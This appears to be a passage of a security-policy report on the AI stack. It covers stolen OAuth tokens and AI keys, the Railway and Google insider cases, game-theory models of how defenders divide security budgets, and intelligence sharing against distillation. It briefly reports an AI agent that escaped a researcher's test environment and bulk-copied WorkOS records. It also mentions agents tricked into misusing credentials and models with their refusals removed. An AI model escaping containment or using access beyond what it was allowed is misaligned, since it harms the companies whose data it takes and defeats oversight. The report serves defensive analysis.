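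From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, thieves used tokens stolen from Salesloft to copy those records. They did not need any flaw in Salesforce itself (Krebs on Security, 2025). A Google analyst said that more than 700 organisations might be affected and that the thieves had automated the copying (Enterprise Security Tech, *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*). The thieves then searched the records for further credentials, such as keys to Amazon's cloud (Paganini, 2025, *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign*).

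Salesloft cancelled the connections on 20 August. Its alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but didn't mention the token theft. Cancelling the Drift tokens didn't disable other keys the thieves had found, such as an Amazon key that a salesperson had pasted into a customer record. Google made the theft public on 26 August. Until then, customers who didn't know about it had no reason to replace those keys.

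A company whose staff all used security keys would have been just as exposed, because it controlled only its own logins. Salesloft stored the tokens, and Salesforce decided which programs could connect. Two days after its first warning, Google found that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email service, which gave them limited access to some Google Workspace accounts.

The order of events fits migration from passwords to tokens only loosely, because the theft came three and a half years after Salesforce's rule. Nobody has shown that these thieves tried passwords first. Their identity is also unsettled. Google linked the theft to a group probably based in China, while the ShinyHunters gang claimed it, according to Field Effect.

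### Stolen access to AI models

Between 30 October and 2 November 2026, three companies that serve software developers disclosed break-ins. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) connected all three with hackers who steal access to AI models, but the companies' own accounts support that connection in only one case.

After a breach, Northflank, which hosts applications, told customers to assume that the attacker had decrypted all their environment variables, the settings where developers commonly keep keys. Customers then reported that someone had used their AI keys without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). At that point Northflank had not explained how the attacker got in. Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, also lost customers'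 environment variables, but Allam's *Security Disclosure* (2026) doesn't mention any misuse of AI keys.

The intruder in the WorkOS case was an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment, according to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026). WorkOS sells login systems, including MFA, to other companies. The agent found an internal sales tool that WorkOS had left open to the internet, and got in with a predictable credential meant for testing. Nothing limited how fast it could make requests, so it copied records in bulk. The researcher came forward and deleted the data. MFA gave no protection because the tool accepted a simple credential from anyone who found it.

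Some criminals resell the AI access they steal. Mandiant investigated one service that offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month and left a victim with almost $1 million in charges (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). Thieves also used a key stolen from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, to consume credits worth about $600,000 (The Hacker News, 2026, *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000*). Google expects criminals to favour exploiting stolen AI access over their older practice of mining cryptocurrency on victims' machines (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*). Criminals would then be changing targets, but profit would explain the change even if no layer had been hardened.

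A break-in at Railway, another hosting company, suggests a link with the distillation campaigns. Railway's *Incident Report* (2026) concludes that the attacker who entered the company's systems on 20 October wanted AI keys to sell to the transfer stations that distillers use. If so, some of the risk that Anthropic and OpenAI reduced by banning accounts may have moved to hosting companies and their customers. But the conclusion about motive is Railway's own, and the keys would be worth stealing even if nobody had banned an account, because a transfer station that pays nothing for its keys can undercut its competitors.

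Railway's account is stronger on what the attacker did after meeting a new barrier. The attacker partly escaped the isolated area where Railway builds customers' software and took a credential meant only for that work. An internal system also accepted the credential for other purposes, which exposed some customers' keys. Railway fixed the flaw and replaced the credential on the evening of 20 October. The attacker tried to escape the build area again and failed, then got in by a second route, helped by a copy of Railway's code taken earlier. Railway removed the attacker the next morning, less than 16 hours after replacing the credential.

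Here the same attacker met a hardened route and found another within hours. AI probably made switching easier. Railway describes a contest between its AI agents and the attacker's, and the security company Wiz believed that the attacker was using models with their refusals removed. That suggests open-weight models, but it isn't evidence that the attacker turned to them after a filtered model refused to help.

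### When the software has its own credentials

An AI agent with a token belongs partly to the people layer and partly to the software layer. Like a help-desk worker, it reads what strangers write and can be tricked into a mistake. It also runs unattended and presents its token without a second factor, as other programs do. An attacker can therefore either trick the agent into misusing its access or steal the token directly, as the Drift thieves did.

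Suppose a company replaces its help desk with an agent that can reset employees' second factors. An attacker who used to deceive a person now has to deceive a model, so staff training no longer helps. If the agent refuses, the attacker may ask for a human. An agent that is deceived can make the same mistake for hundreds of callers before anyone notices.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for an agent's credential. An employee approves the connection, the agent's maker stores the token, and the employer may know about neither. In February 2026, an infostealer infected Context.ai, which makes an AI tool, and the attackers later used access delegated to that tool to enter Vercel, a web-hosting company. By then they had been inside Context.ai for about two months, according to Trend Micro (2026). Hardening every employee's login at Vercel would not have protected the access that Context.ai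 held. Vercel did not close the incident until 16 October (Vercel, 2026).

Companies often give such credentials more power than the job requires, which is why LiteLLM's unrevoked key did so much damage. Defang, which helps developers put software online, gave an ordinary testing program permission to change how the company released software. An attacker acting as that program added code and labelled it a release. Because of that label, the production system ran the code, which copied the company's main credentials (Defang, 2026). A person asking for such wide access would probably have had to justify it.

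### An insider at Google

Linwei Ding copied Google's AI secrets even though Google had one of the strongest login systems of the time and had required security keys for years. The keys did not stop Ding because he was authorized to log in. The part of Ding's conviction that still stands, for theft, covers seven counts, according to the Department of Justice. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that each count carries up to ten years in prison.

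Nothing suggests that Google's login security pushed anyone towards recruiting Ding. Google's monitoring of copied files may have changed how Ding carried out the theft, though it didn't prevent it. According to the indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking app on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. Prosecutors said this helped Ding avoid immediate detection.

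This case was difficult because honest engineers also open confidential files every day. It didn't involve one layer's owner failing to warn another's, since Google owned the files, the laptop's security settings and the login.

### Controls on credentials and copying

Short-lived tokens limit how long a theft remains useful. The Drift thieves used their tokens for at least ten days. If each token had expired after an hour, they would have had to steal about 240 to keep access to one customer for that long. But they also stole refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, so shortening the life of the access tokens alone would not have stopped them. After attackers stole customers' credentials in November 2026 from Airbyte, a company that moves data between systems, Airbyte replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones that each allow only a few actions, according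 to *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident* (Tricot, 2026). It is too early to tell how well this works at Airbyte. As short-lived tokens become more common, attackers have more reason to attack the system that issues them, as the second LiteLLM attacker did. A token's limits also hold only if every system enforces them, and Railway's did not.

A spending cap limits how much a thief can spend with a stolen key, however they got it. Mandiant recommends caps, along with limits on which models a key can use. If every stolen key stopped working after $5,000 of use, a reseller who needs $1 million of model time would have to steal 200. Some resellers would give up, and others would steal from more companies. The cap could also cut off the company's own customers during a busy week. Thieves are already working on ways around billing controls. One attacker that Mandiant describes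 repeatedly created and deleted temporary accounts while watching the victim's bill.

Two-person approval prevents one bribed or deceived employee from releasing software or copying a model's weights alone, though the case for it rests more on reasoning than on measurement. LiteLLM's two-person approval failed in October because it checked for two credentials, and the intruder had stolen both. Requiring each person to tap a physical key for every approval would block an intruder who had only stolen credentials. An attacker would then have to deceive or bribe both people, or find an administrator who can suspend the rule.

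Limits on copying work better when the thief needs to take more data. WorkOS concluded that a limit on requests would have helped against its intruder, who took records in bulk. Such a limit would have done little against Ding, who took more than two thousand pages in about 11 months, or roughly nine pages per working day. No company could set a limit that low for its engineers. Limits are more practical for model weights because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, and a thief restricted to one gigabyte a day would need almost three years to copy it. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and that access to the weights requires a second person's authorisation. There is no public count of thefts that either control has stopped.

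Such a limit gives someone stealing from an AI company a reason to look for something smaller than the weights. A few pages on how to train a model may be worth nearly as much to a competitor with enough chips. An engineer can remember those pages, and the competitor can offer that engineer a job.

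## What game models predict for separate and joint defenders

A company that could predict where attackers would turn next would divide its security budget differently. In simplified cases, game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show how that division would change.

### Spreading one budget over three layers

In the worked example from the first section, a company has six units of security budget. Each unit cuts an attacker's chance of success at one layer by five percentage points. A successful attack is worth 100 and an attempt costs 32. When the company puts all six units into software, the attacker switches to the staff, and the company's expected loss is still 40.

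Suppose the company instead puts four units into software and two into people. The attacker's chance of success is then 30% at every layer. An attack would bring in 30 on average and cost 32, so the attacker gives up and the expected loss falls to zero.

The company can find this split by spending each unit on the layer where the attacker's expected gain is currently largest. When two layers tie, it can start with either.

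| Unit | Spent on | Software | People | Data | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 40% | 30% | 50 |
| 1 | Software | 45% | 40% | 30% | 45 |
| 2 | Software | 40% | 40% | 30% | 40 |
| 3 | Software | 35% | 40% | 30% | 40 |
| 4 | People | 35% | 35% | 30% | 35 |
| 5 | Software | 30% | 35% | 30% | 35 |
| 6 | People | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 |

The third and fifth units seem to achieve nothing, because another layer remains just as easy to attack as before. The sixth seems to provide most of the protection, but it would not have stopped the attacker without the other five. A manager who judged each purchase by the losses it prevented would probably stop after the second.

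The rule works this neatly because the company knows the chances of success and faces a single attacker, for whom every attack costs the same. If deceiving an employee cost the attacker 20 instead of 32, a 30% chance of success would still be worth taking, and the company would have to spend two more units on its staff to deter the attack. A state that values the prize at 1,000 would also keep attacking, because its expected gain at a 30% chance would be 268. Spreading the budget would help by lowering the state's chance of success from 40% to 30%, but it would not stop the attacks.

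The number of layers matters too. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) sets out a standard game in which both sides divide their resources among several points, and the defender wins only by committing more than the attacker at every point. The attacker's relative strength is

number of points × attacker's resources / defender's resources

If the attacker has 30 units of resources and the defender has 90, the attacker's strength is 1 when there are three points to defend and 2 when there are six. Each new component that could let an attacker in therefore leaves the defender with fewer resources per point.

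### A different owner for each layer

Suppose that three organisations own the three layers, and each spends two units on its own layer. The attacker's chances of success become 40% through software, 30% through people and 20% through data. The attacker goes through software, and the expected loss is 40 again. The owners together have as much money as the single company had, but two units went to the data layer, which the attacker would not have chosen anyway.

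Owners who can choose how much to spend may do even worse. In a simple example, two companies would each lose 100 in an attack. The attacker sees how well each is protected, attacks the less protected one and always succeeds, so protection only diverts the attack. If one company spends 30, the other can spend 31 to avoid losing 100, and the first would then prefer to spend 32. This continues until outspending the other company would cost more than 100, when it is cheaper to spend nothing and accept the attack. The other company can then cut its spending to almost nothing, and the two start outspending each other again.

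Economists call this contest an all-pay auction because every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize, which here is being left alone. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) showed that two equal bidders have only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies where neither bidder can do better by changing only their own. In it, each bidder picks an amount at random, with every amount from zero to the value of the prize equally likely.

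Each company therefore spends 50 on average. If it spends x, the attacker chooses it with probability 1 − x/100, so its expected total cost is

x + 100 × (1 − x/100) = 100

whatever x is. Together the two companies bear a cost of 200, made up of 100 in protection and 100 in damage from the attack, which still happens. If neither had spent anything, the attacker would have hit one of them and the total would have been 100.

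In this race, the company with more to lose is attacked less often. If one company would lose 200 and the other 100, the formulas in the same paper imply that the first spends 50 on average and the second 25, and that the attacker hits the second company three times out of four. A large AI developer and a small supplier might be in similar positions, except that an attack on the supplier may also harm the developer.

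The race also depends on visible protection, because a company can't divert an attacker who doesn't know which company spent more. With a hidden control such as Lojack, the problem was that car owners had too little reason to buy it.

### How large the waste can be

Protection usually stops some attacks and diverts others, but separate owners can still spend too much on it. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) models n defenders who each own one target worth v and can protect it fully at a cost of c. The attacker sees each target's probability of being protected and attacks the target with the lowest. If v is at least c, the only equilibrium is for every owner to protect their target fully.

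Someone who owned all the targets would protect them only if v, the value of one target, were at least n × c, the cost of protecting all n. Protecting nine targets out of ten would be pointless, because the attacker would choose the tenth. If ten targets are worth 100 each and protecting one costs 20, ten separate owners would spend 200 in total to prevent a single loss of 100, while a joint owner would protect nothing and accept the loss.

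The ratio between these costs, 2 in this case, is called the price of anarchy. It would be 10 with 50 owners, and it has no upper limit in this version of the model. Lou and colleagues found that the lack of a limit depends on an unrealistic assumption, that a target costs its owner nothing when nobody attacks it. If each target also has a running cost of 20, both the separate owners and the joint owner pay it, so the ratio never rises above about 2, however many owners there are. The wasted money still grows with each new owner.

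*Contagion and Observability In Security Domains* (Bachrach, Draief and Goyal, 2016) reached a similar result for protection that works only some of the time. Two defenders each have an asset worth 1, and an attack on a defender with security level s succeeds with probability 1/(1 + s). If security level s costs s and an attack can't spread, the paper's formulas imply that each defender spends two-thirds of its asset's value on average. The attack still succeeds two-thirds of the time, so on average neither defender has anything left. Acting together, they would buy no security and lose one of the two assets.

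Bachrach and colleagues therefore recommend taxing security when attackers can see it. Applying this policy to AI companies would be risky, because the model behind it includes only harm to the defenders.

### When somebody else bears the harm

The first LiteLLM compromise, in March 2026, also affected the data supplier Mercor, which had no control over how LiteLLM protected its releases. Security economics often illustrates this kind of dependence with airline baggage. *Interdependent Defense Games* (2012) explains that an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The careful airline gets less for its money, and the careless one doesn't bear all the harm it causes, so both have a reason to spend too little on screening.

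Bachrach and colleagues' model includes this effect as the probability that a successful attack spreads to the other defender. As that probability rises, separate defenders buy less security on average, because diverting an attack to a neighbour helps little if it then comes back. Joint defenders, by contrast, buy no security while the probability is below one-half and start buying it once the probability is higher. When a successful attack is certain to spread, one possible equilibrium is that separate defenders both buy nothing, although both would gain from agreeing to buy some.

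Lou and colleagues simulated how the two effects combine. They divided 64 connected targets among different numbers of owners and let a successful attack spread along each connection with a set probability. When attacks seldom spread, little protection was needed. Dividing the targets among more owners eventually led to too much protection, and results were worst when every target had a different owner.

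When attacks spread easily, owners mostly protected too little, and dividing ownership moderately could be worse than dividing it completely. An owner with 16 of the 64 targets has little reason to protect anything, because if it protects one target, the attacker may choose another of its targets, or a neighbour's target from which the attack spreads back. The most important targets also tended to lie where several owners' networks met, and each owner could leave protecting them to the others.

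An owner with a single target can't divert the attacker to another target of its own, so it gains by being slightly better protected than the weakest of the others. The other owners have the same incentive. The resulting race wastes money when targets are independent, but here it raises protection, in some cases to nearly the best level. This isn't a good argument for breaking up ownership, because it depends on two bad incentives happening to offset each other.

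The AI stack probably resembles the moderate case. A cloud provider or model developer controls many components, and a failure in one can spread to other companies, so too little protection would be the greater danger. But the results depended on how the targets were connected. On sections of three real power networks, most ways of dividing ownership came close to the best result, and the main problem was too much protection when ownership was very fragmented.

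### Joint defenders may spend less

Deck, Foster and Song (2012), in *Alliances in Defense against an Opportunistic Opponent*, predicted that when an attacker can choose between two defenders, an alliance makes a successful attack more likely but leaves the defenders better off. The allies no longer race to outspend each other on security, so they spend less and keep more of what they own.

In a laboratory experiment, allied defenders did earn more, but successful attacks became less likely, contrary to the prediction. *Defense Against An Opportunistic Challenger* (Deck, Foster and Song, 2015), the published version of the study, reports that people playing the attacker spent more than is optimal in theory. The defenders seemed to expect this and adjusted. The results are encouraging for alliances, but the defenders were protecting only their own earnings. Companies could save money through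 an alliance while leaving their customers more exposed.

Joint planning can also change which controls are worth funding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fixed budget for detecting and preventing attacks on the financial system, where detection can deflect attacks elsewhere. In the model, once attackers are capable enough, the best plan for the system as a whole spends nothing on detection and puts the money into prevention and reducing the firms' shared dependencies. The more detection deflects attacks, the lower the level of attacker capability at which this happens.

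A single firm would presumably keep paying for detection that sends attackers to its competitors. But spending nothing on detection would be hard to justify in practice. In the second LiteLLM compromise, in October 2026, an outside researcher reported the malicious release within half an hour. PyPI blocked it a little over an hour later, which protected users who had not yet installed it.

Owners could pool their security budgets, but they would have to agree on what to protect first, and each has a reason to exaggerate the importance of its own layer. In *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games*, Gan, Elkind and colleagues looked for rules that would reduce waste and give defenders reasons to join, report their priorities honestly and carry out the agreed plan. They proved that no set of rules can guarantee all of this, though some achieve part of it.

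### Attacks admitted, covered and left over

The models so far have a fixed list of targets, but an AI system can become open to new attacks whenever its developer lets it read longer documents or use another tool. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) include this growth in possible attacks in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment; here, the defender commits first.

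The system admits a certain set of attacks, meaning those that its current features make possible. The defence covers some of them. The remainder is what an attacker can still use:

remainder = attacks admitted − attacks covered

In each round, testers find some of the remainder and developers repair what they find. Suppose the system admits a fixed number of attacks, N, and testers have at least a chance ε of finding any uncovered attack in each round. If every repair works and later updates preserve it, the chance that any attack remains after t rounds is at most

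N × (1 − ε)^t

If there are 1,000 attacks and the developer has a 5% chance of finding any one attack in each round, it can be 99% sure of having covered them all after 225 rounds.

When the set of attacks keeps growing, the defence still covers each attack eventually, but it may never cover all of them at once. Suppose ten new attacks become possible every week and each takes four weeks to find and fix. About 40 are then open to an attacker at any moment, even though the developer eventually fixes every one.

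Defenders need far fewer rounds of testing when each repair blocks a whole family of attacks. For example, a limit on what an agent may do can block many differently worded injections at once. If testers try one of 1,000 attacks at random in each round and each repair covers only that attack, they need about 7,500 rounds on average to repair all 1,000. If the attacks fall into 20 equal families and one repair covers a whole family, they need about 72 rounds on average.

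The assumption that updates preserve earlier repairs does not always hold. GPT-6.2, for example, became less resistant to its own users. A developer that tests each new model only against the latest attacks could miss such a loss.

### When deterrence is worth its price

Majumdar and Chavan also ask how much a defender should spend. In this part of the model, the defender and the attacker race to find the same flaw. The defender finds flaws at rate m and, after a break-in, repairs the damage at rate μ. The attacker gives up if

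m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where v is the value of access per unit of time, r is how productive the attacker's search is and c is what each unit of search effort costs. In the paper's example, the right-hand side is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1, which gives the attacker a 50% chance of getting in. The defender can deter the attacker by doubling both rates or by making one of them four times as high.

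Deterrence may cost more than it saves. Suppose it costs 1.5 to raise the discovery rate by one unit and 2 to raise the repair rate by one unit, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that an intruder has access. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Choice | Extra spending | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing more | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Minimise the total | 1.40 | 1.63 | 3.03 |
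| Deter the attacker | 3.43 | 0 | 3.43 |

The cheapest choice for the defender leaves the attacker with a one-in-three chance of getting in. That may be sensible for the defender, but the calculation includes only the defender's own loss. If customers lose another 8 per unit of time, the total loss doubles, and full deterrence becomes the cheapest choice for the defender and customers combined. The owner of a single layer would not choose full deterrence unless required to pay for the customers' losses.

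Attackers' effort can also be a misleading measure of a defender's success. Zhuang and Bier (2007) showed that more defence can make an attacker either reduce its effort or increase it to compensate. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, if the defender's discovery rate rises from 0.25 to 1 and the other figures in the example stay the same, the attacker's effort rises by a third, but the chance of a break-in still falls from 75% to 50%.

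Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers to illustrate the model, so these costs aren't estimates for any real company. The model has only one defender and one opportunity to attack, so it can show when an attacker stops searching there, but not whether the attacker moves to another defender's layer.

### Faster attacks and faster repairs

AI can help attackers exploit flaws faster and defenders patch them faster. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi et al., 2026) models a system's open flaws as a queue. New flaws join the queue, and each leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. A longer queue gives attackers more opportunities.

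Their results suggest that defenders need spare capacity. When patching capacity matched the rate at which new flaws arrived, attackers exploited about seven flaws in 100. When capacity was twice as high, they exploited fewer than one in 300. Yun and colleagues then modelled AI that made flaws arrive, and attackers exploit them, four times as fast, with and without the same improvement in patching.

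| Per unit of time | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 |

When AI helped both sides equally, the number of exploits rose fourfold. This increase was exactly proportional, although the paper's introduction describes it as faster than proportional. The increase was disproportionate only when defenders had no AI, with exploits rising to more than six times the original rate.

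The figures are also rough because they don't account for every flaw. In a steady queue, flaws must leave as fast as they arrive, so five arrivals and at most 2.5 patches imply at least 2.5 exploits, not 2.06. Correcting this would give at least 10 exploits with AI on both sides and 17.5 with AI for attackers only, so the general conclusion would stand.

The fourfold rise also depends on the assumption that AI makes flaws appear four times as fast. If five flaws still arrived per unit of time, and AI sped up only patching and exploitation, the same equations would give no more than about 0.1 exploits. Defenders would have twice the capacity they needed, and few flaws would stay open long enough for anyone to exploit them. The predicted number of exploits therefore depends heavily on whether AI mainly helps people work through a limited stock of flaws or keeps adding new ones, for instance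 by writing more software.

Yun and colleagues tested their queue model against records of 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects from 2016 to 2024. Patching times varied widely, and a few flaws stayed open so long that an old backlog could affect risk far into the future. In a simulation with the same total budget, moving patching effort to the periods that needed it most reduced the average number of open flaws by 45%, from about 268 to 147.

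That gain may be hard to obtain in practice. The simulation treats patching at all 260 projects as one pool of effort that a single planner can direct. Separate teams maintain the real projects, and a volunteer with a quiet month on one can't easily save that time for a busy month on another. The records also don't include attacks, so a shorter queue shows only that there was less to attack. Like Majumdar and Chavan's model, the queue covers a single component and can't show attackers moving to another.

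### What real defenders know

All the calculations for the three-layer company assume that it knows the attacker's chances of success. If the attacker's initial chance of success through people is 43% instead of the 40% the company assumed, that chance is 33% after the company spreads its six units. The attacker then has an expected gain of 1 from attacking and goes ahead, so the company's expected loss is 33 instead of zero. A real company would want a margin for error, which costs money.

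Few companies could estimate such chances to within three percentage points. An AI developer can test how often a planted instruction fools its model, but it probably has no comparable figure for its help desk or its suppliers. Before the first compromise, for example, LiteLLM would have had to estimate the chance that somebody would steal its publishing passwords through another company's security scanner.

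Defenders may be slow to correct bad estimates through practice, because attackers learn too. *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017) reports an experiment in which people defended less successfully against attackers who adapted to them than against attackers who chose at random.

A defender can also wait to see which layer attackers choose. In the repeated game described earlier, Böhme and Moore calculated the best number of defences against 25 possible threats for different levels of uncertainty about what each attack costs. They compared a defender who must buy every defence at the start with one who can add more later.

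| Uncertainty | Defences if bought only once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

The defender who can buy only once adds a defence when there is a little uncertainty, but with a lot of uncertainty doesn't know what to protect and gives up entirely. The defender who can wait starts with fewer defences, suffers some attacks and then repairs the weaknesses they reveal. At the second level of uncertainty in the table, waiting allows more attacks but raises the return on security spending from 31% to 53%, because less is spent on layers that nobody would have attacked.

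This strategy suits a company that notices its mistakes and can survive them. In Böhme and Moore's example, each attack costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can afford to learn from several attacks. A cloud provider might learn this way from stolen computing time, which appears on a bill. An AI developer can't rely on this strategy to protect its weights, because it can't get stolen weights back and may not find out about the theft.

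## Shared intelligence, common standards and audits

An AI developer may not notice that somebody is copying its model or its weights. But a cloud provider that rented machines to the attacker, or a competitor that banned the same customer, may have seen part of the attack. Defenders can share what they know, follow the same standards, test several layers together or let an outside auditor check them. All four have at least begun, but there is little evidence of how many attacks any of them has stopped.

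### What one company cannot see

In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model developers look for signs of bulk copying, such as a new account that goes straight to its maximum usage. They also recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the copies are worth less, and compare the activity they see with what other developers, cloud platforms and resellers see.

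Sharing intelligence matters because distillers split up their requests. Anthropic found proxy services that spread traffic across its own interface and other companies' clouds. Suppose every developer investigates customers who send more than 10,000 similar requests a day. A distiller that sends 8,000 a day to each of five developers collects 40,000 answers a day without triggering an investigation. Somebody would have to add up the five counts to notice.

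Sharing can also reduce false alarms. Suppose two developers serve the same 100,000 honest customers and 50 distillers, and each developer's test flags 1% of the honest customers and 60% of the distillers. A developer working alone flags 1,000 honest customers and 30 distillers. If it acts only when both tests flag the same customer, and the tests make their mistakes independently, it flags 10 honest customers and 18 distillers. It misses more distillers, but most of the customers it flags are now distillers. Real tests would be less independent, since a translation agency that sends thousands of similar requests, for example, would look odd to both developers.

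False alarms do the most damage when a developer responds to suspected distillers by altering its answers. A customer who loses an account knows it and can complain, but one who gets subtly worse answers may never find out. In the example, a developer working alone would give bad answers to 33 honest customers for every distiller.

A distiller could also send the same question to two developers' models and discard the answers that differ. For questions with a definite answer, this would remove most of one developer's alterations, at roughly twice the price.

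### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

Developers share intelligence mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (requests that get round a model's safety training); threats, such as who is attacking and how; and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for instance to improve a filter or fix their own systems.

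In its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the Forum said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives the number of warnings sent, accounts blocked or attacks prevented, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the agreement has made. One useful figure would be how long the other members take to block an attack after one member first reports it.

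The Forum brings together model developers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also three of the largest cloud providers. But its agreement covers risks specific to advanced models, and its membership leaves out much of the stack, including start-ups, small software suppliers like LiteLLM, and the resellers through which distillers buy access. The Forum plans to try sharing information with outsiders, starting with other leading AI developers.

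In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun using the Forum to help each other detect distillation. Their cooperation seems to stop at detection. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has testified that members had to be cautious even about discussing how to spot distillers and have not yet discussed how to stop them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes the testimony, attributes these limits to competition law.

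### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who exchange information about their customers, or agree how to treat them, can look like a cartel. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. But according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), their statement made an exception for information that might reveal business details or affect prices.

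Evidence of distillation can fall close to that exception. Just Security cites a CNAS list of information that developers could usefully compare: account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A record of how much a customer buys, and for what, would also interest a competitor's sales staff. Hashed prompts reveal less. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, so two developers can compare codes to see whether they received the same prompt without sharing the text. However, changing one character produces a different code, so a distiller can avoid a match by varying its prompts slightly.

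Companies that exchange data about ordinary cyber threats, such as malicious software packages, have firmer protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law doesn't cover distillation, and it may not last. Congress has repeatedly let it lapse and then renewed it for short periods, and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Thirty-five business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal. The House of Representatives included one in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not.

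A bill introduced in July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect cooperation against several AI risks, including theft and distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks.

It would also have to warn the Justice Department in advance, though accounts differ on when this is required. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary from the office of Senator Schiff, one of the sponsors, says notice is required "before any coordinated action". Just Security, whose authors advised the sponsors, mentions the requirement only for agreements to delay a model. If two companies had to notify the government before blocking the same attacker, a distiller that switches routes automatically would have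 plenty of time to do so.

Agreements to delay models are the contentious part. The bill's supporters argue that a limited release could slow distillers, but only if developers of similar models all hold back, since a distiller needs just one of them. Antitrust law also normally forbids competitors from agreeing to withhold products. AI companies have asked for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had sought to put an AI exemption in the defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether companies need an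 exemption.

A law that covered only the exchange of threat data would probably meet less resistance. New guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would be quicker still. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks Congress for clear guidance of this kind, especially on distillation. But guidance would not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

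Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that some measures against distillation might draw resources away from defending against other threats, such as break-ins and insiders. Toner preferred measures that help against several threats at once, including shared intelligence. That advice suits a layered system, because a state that can no longer copy a model's answers may still be able to bribe an engineer. A warning about the state's recruiters would be useful even if it had never tried distillation.

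### Standards for levels and standards for controls

A common standard lets companies coordinate without exchanging secrets. Three are especially relevant to AI.

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes which attackers a company could probably stop from stealing its weights. A company at the lowest level could stop amateurs, one at the third could stop criminal gangs and insiders, and one at the fifth could stop the most important operations of the most capable states. The levels are voluntary, but Google DeepMind has used them in its safety framework.

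The US standards agency, NIST, is adapting two of its general security documents to AI. The first, the Cybersecurity Framework, lists results an organisation should aim for, such as knowing what equipment it has. NIST published a preliminary draft of an AI version in December 2025. The second, its control catalogue, lists specific protections. In August 2025, NIST proposed selections from it for different uses of AI, such as running agents or developing models. US government agencies have to follow the general catalogue, but it is voluntary for most private companies.

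The European standards body ETSI published a baseline for AI security in April 2025 and has since made it a formal European standard. The baseline sets out 13 principles, including protecting infrastructure, securing the supply chain and monitoring the system's behaviour, and divides the duties among several roles, such as the developer, the operator and the data custodian.

These standards would guide the three-layer company from the worked example in different ways. The table compares three simplified rules that a standard might set, treating each of the company's six budget units as one control.

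| Rule | Software | People | Data | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy any six controls (all spent on software) | 20% | 40% | 30% | 40 |
| Buy two controls for each layer | 40% | 30% | 20% | 40 |
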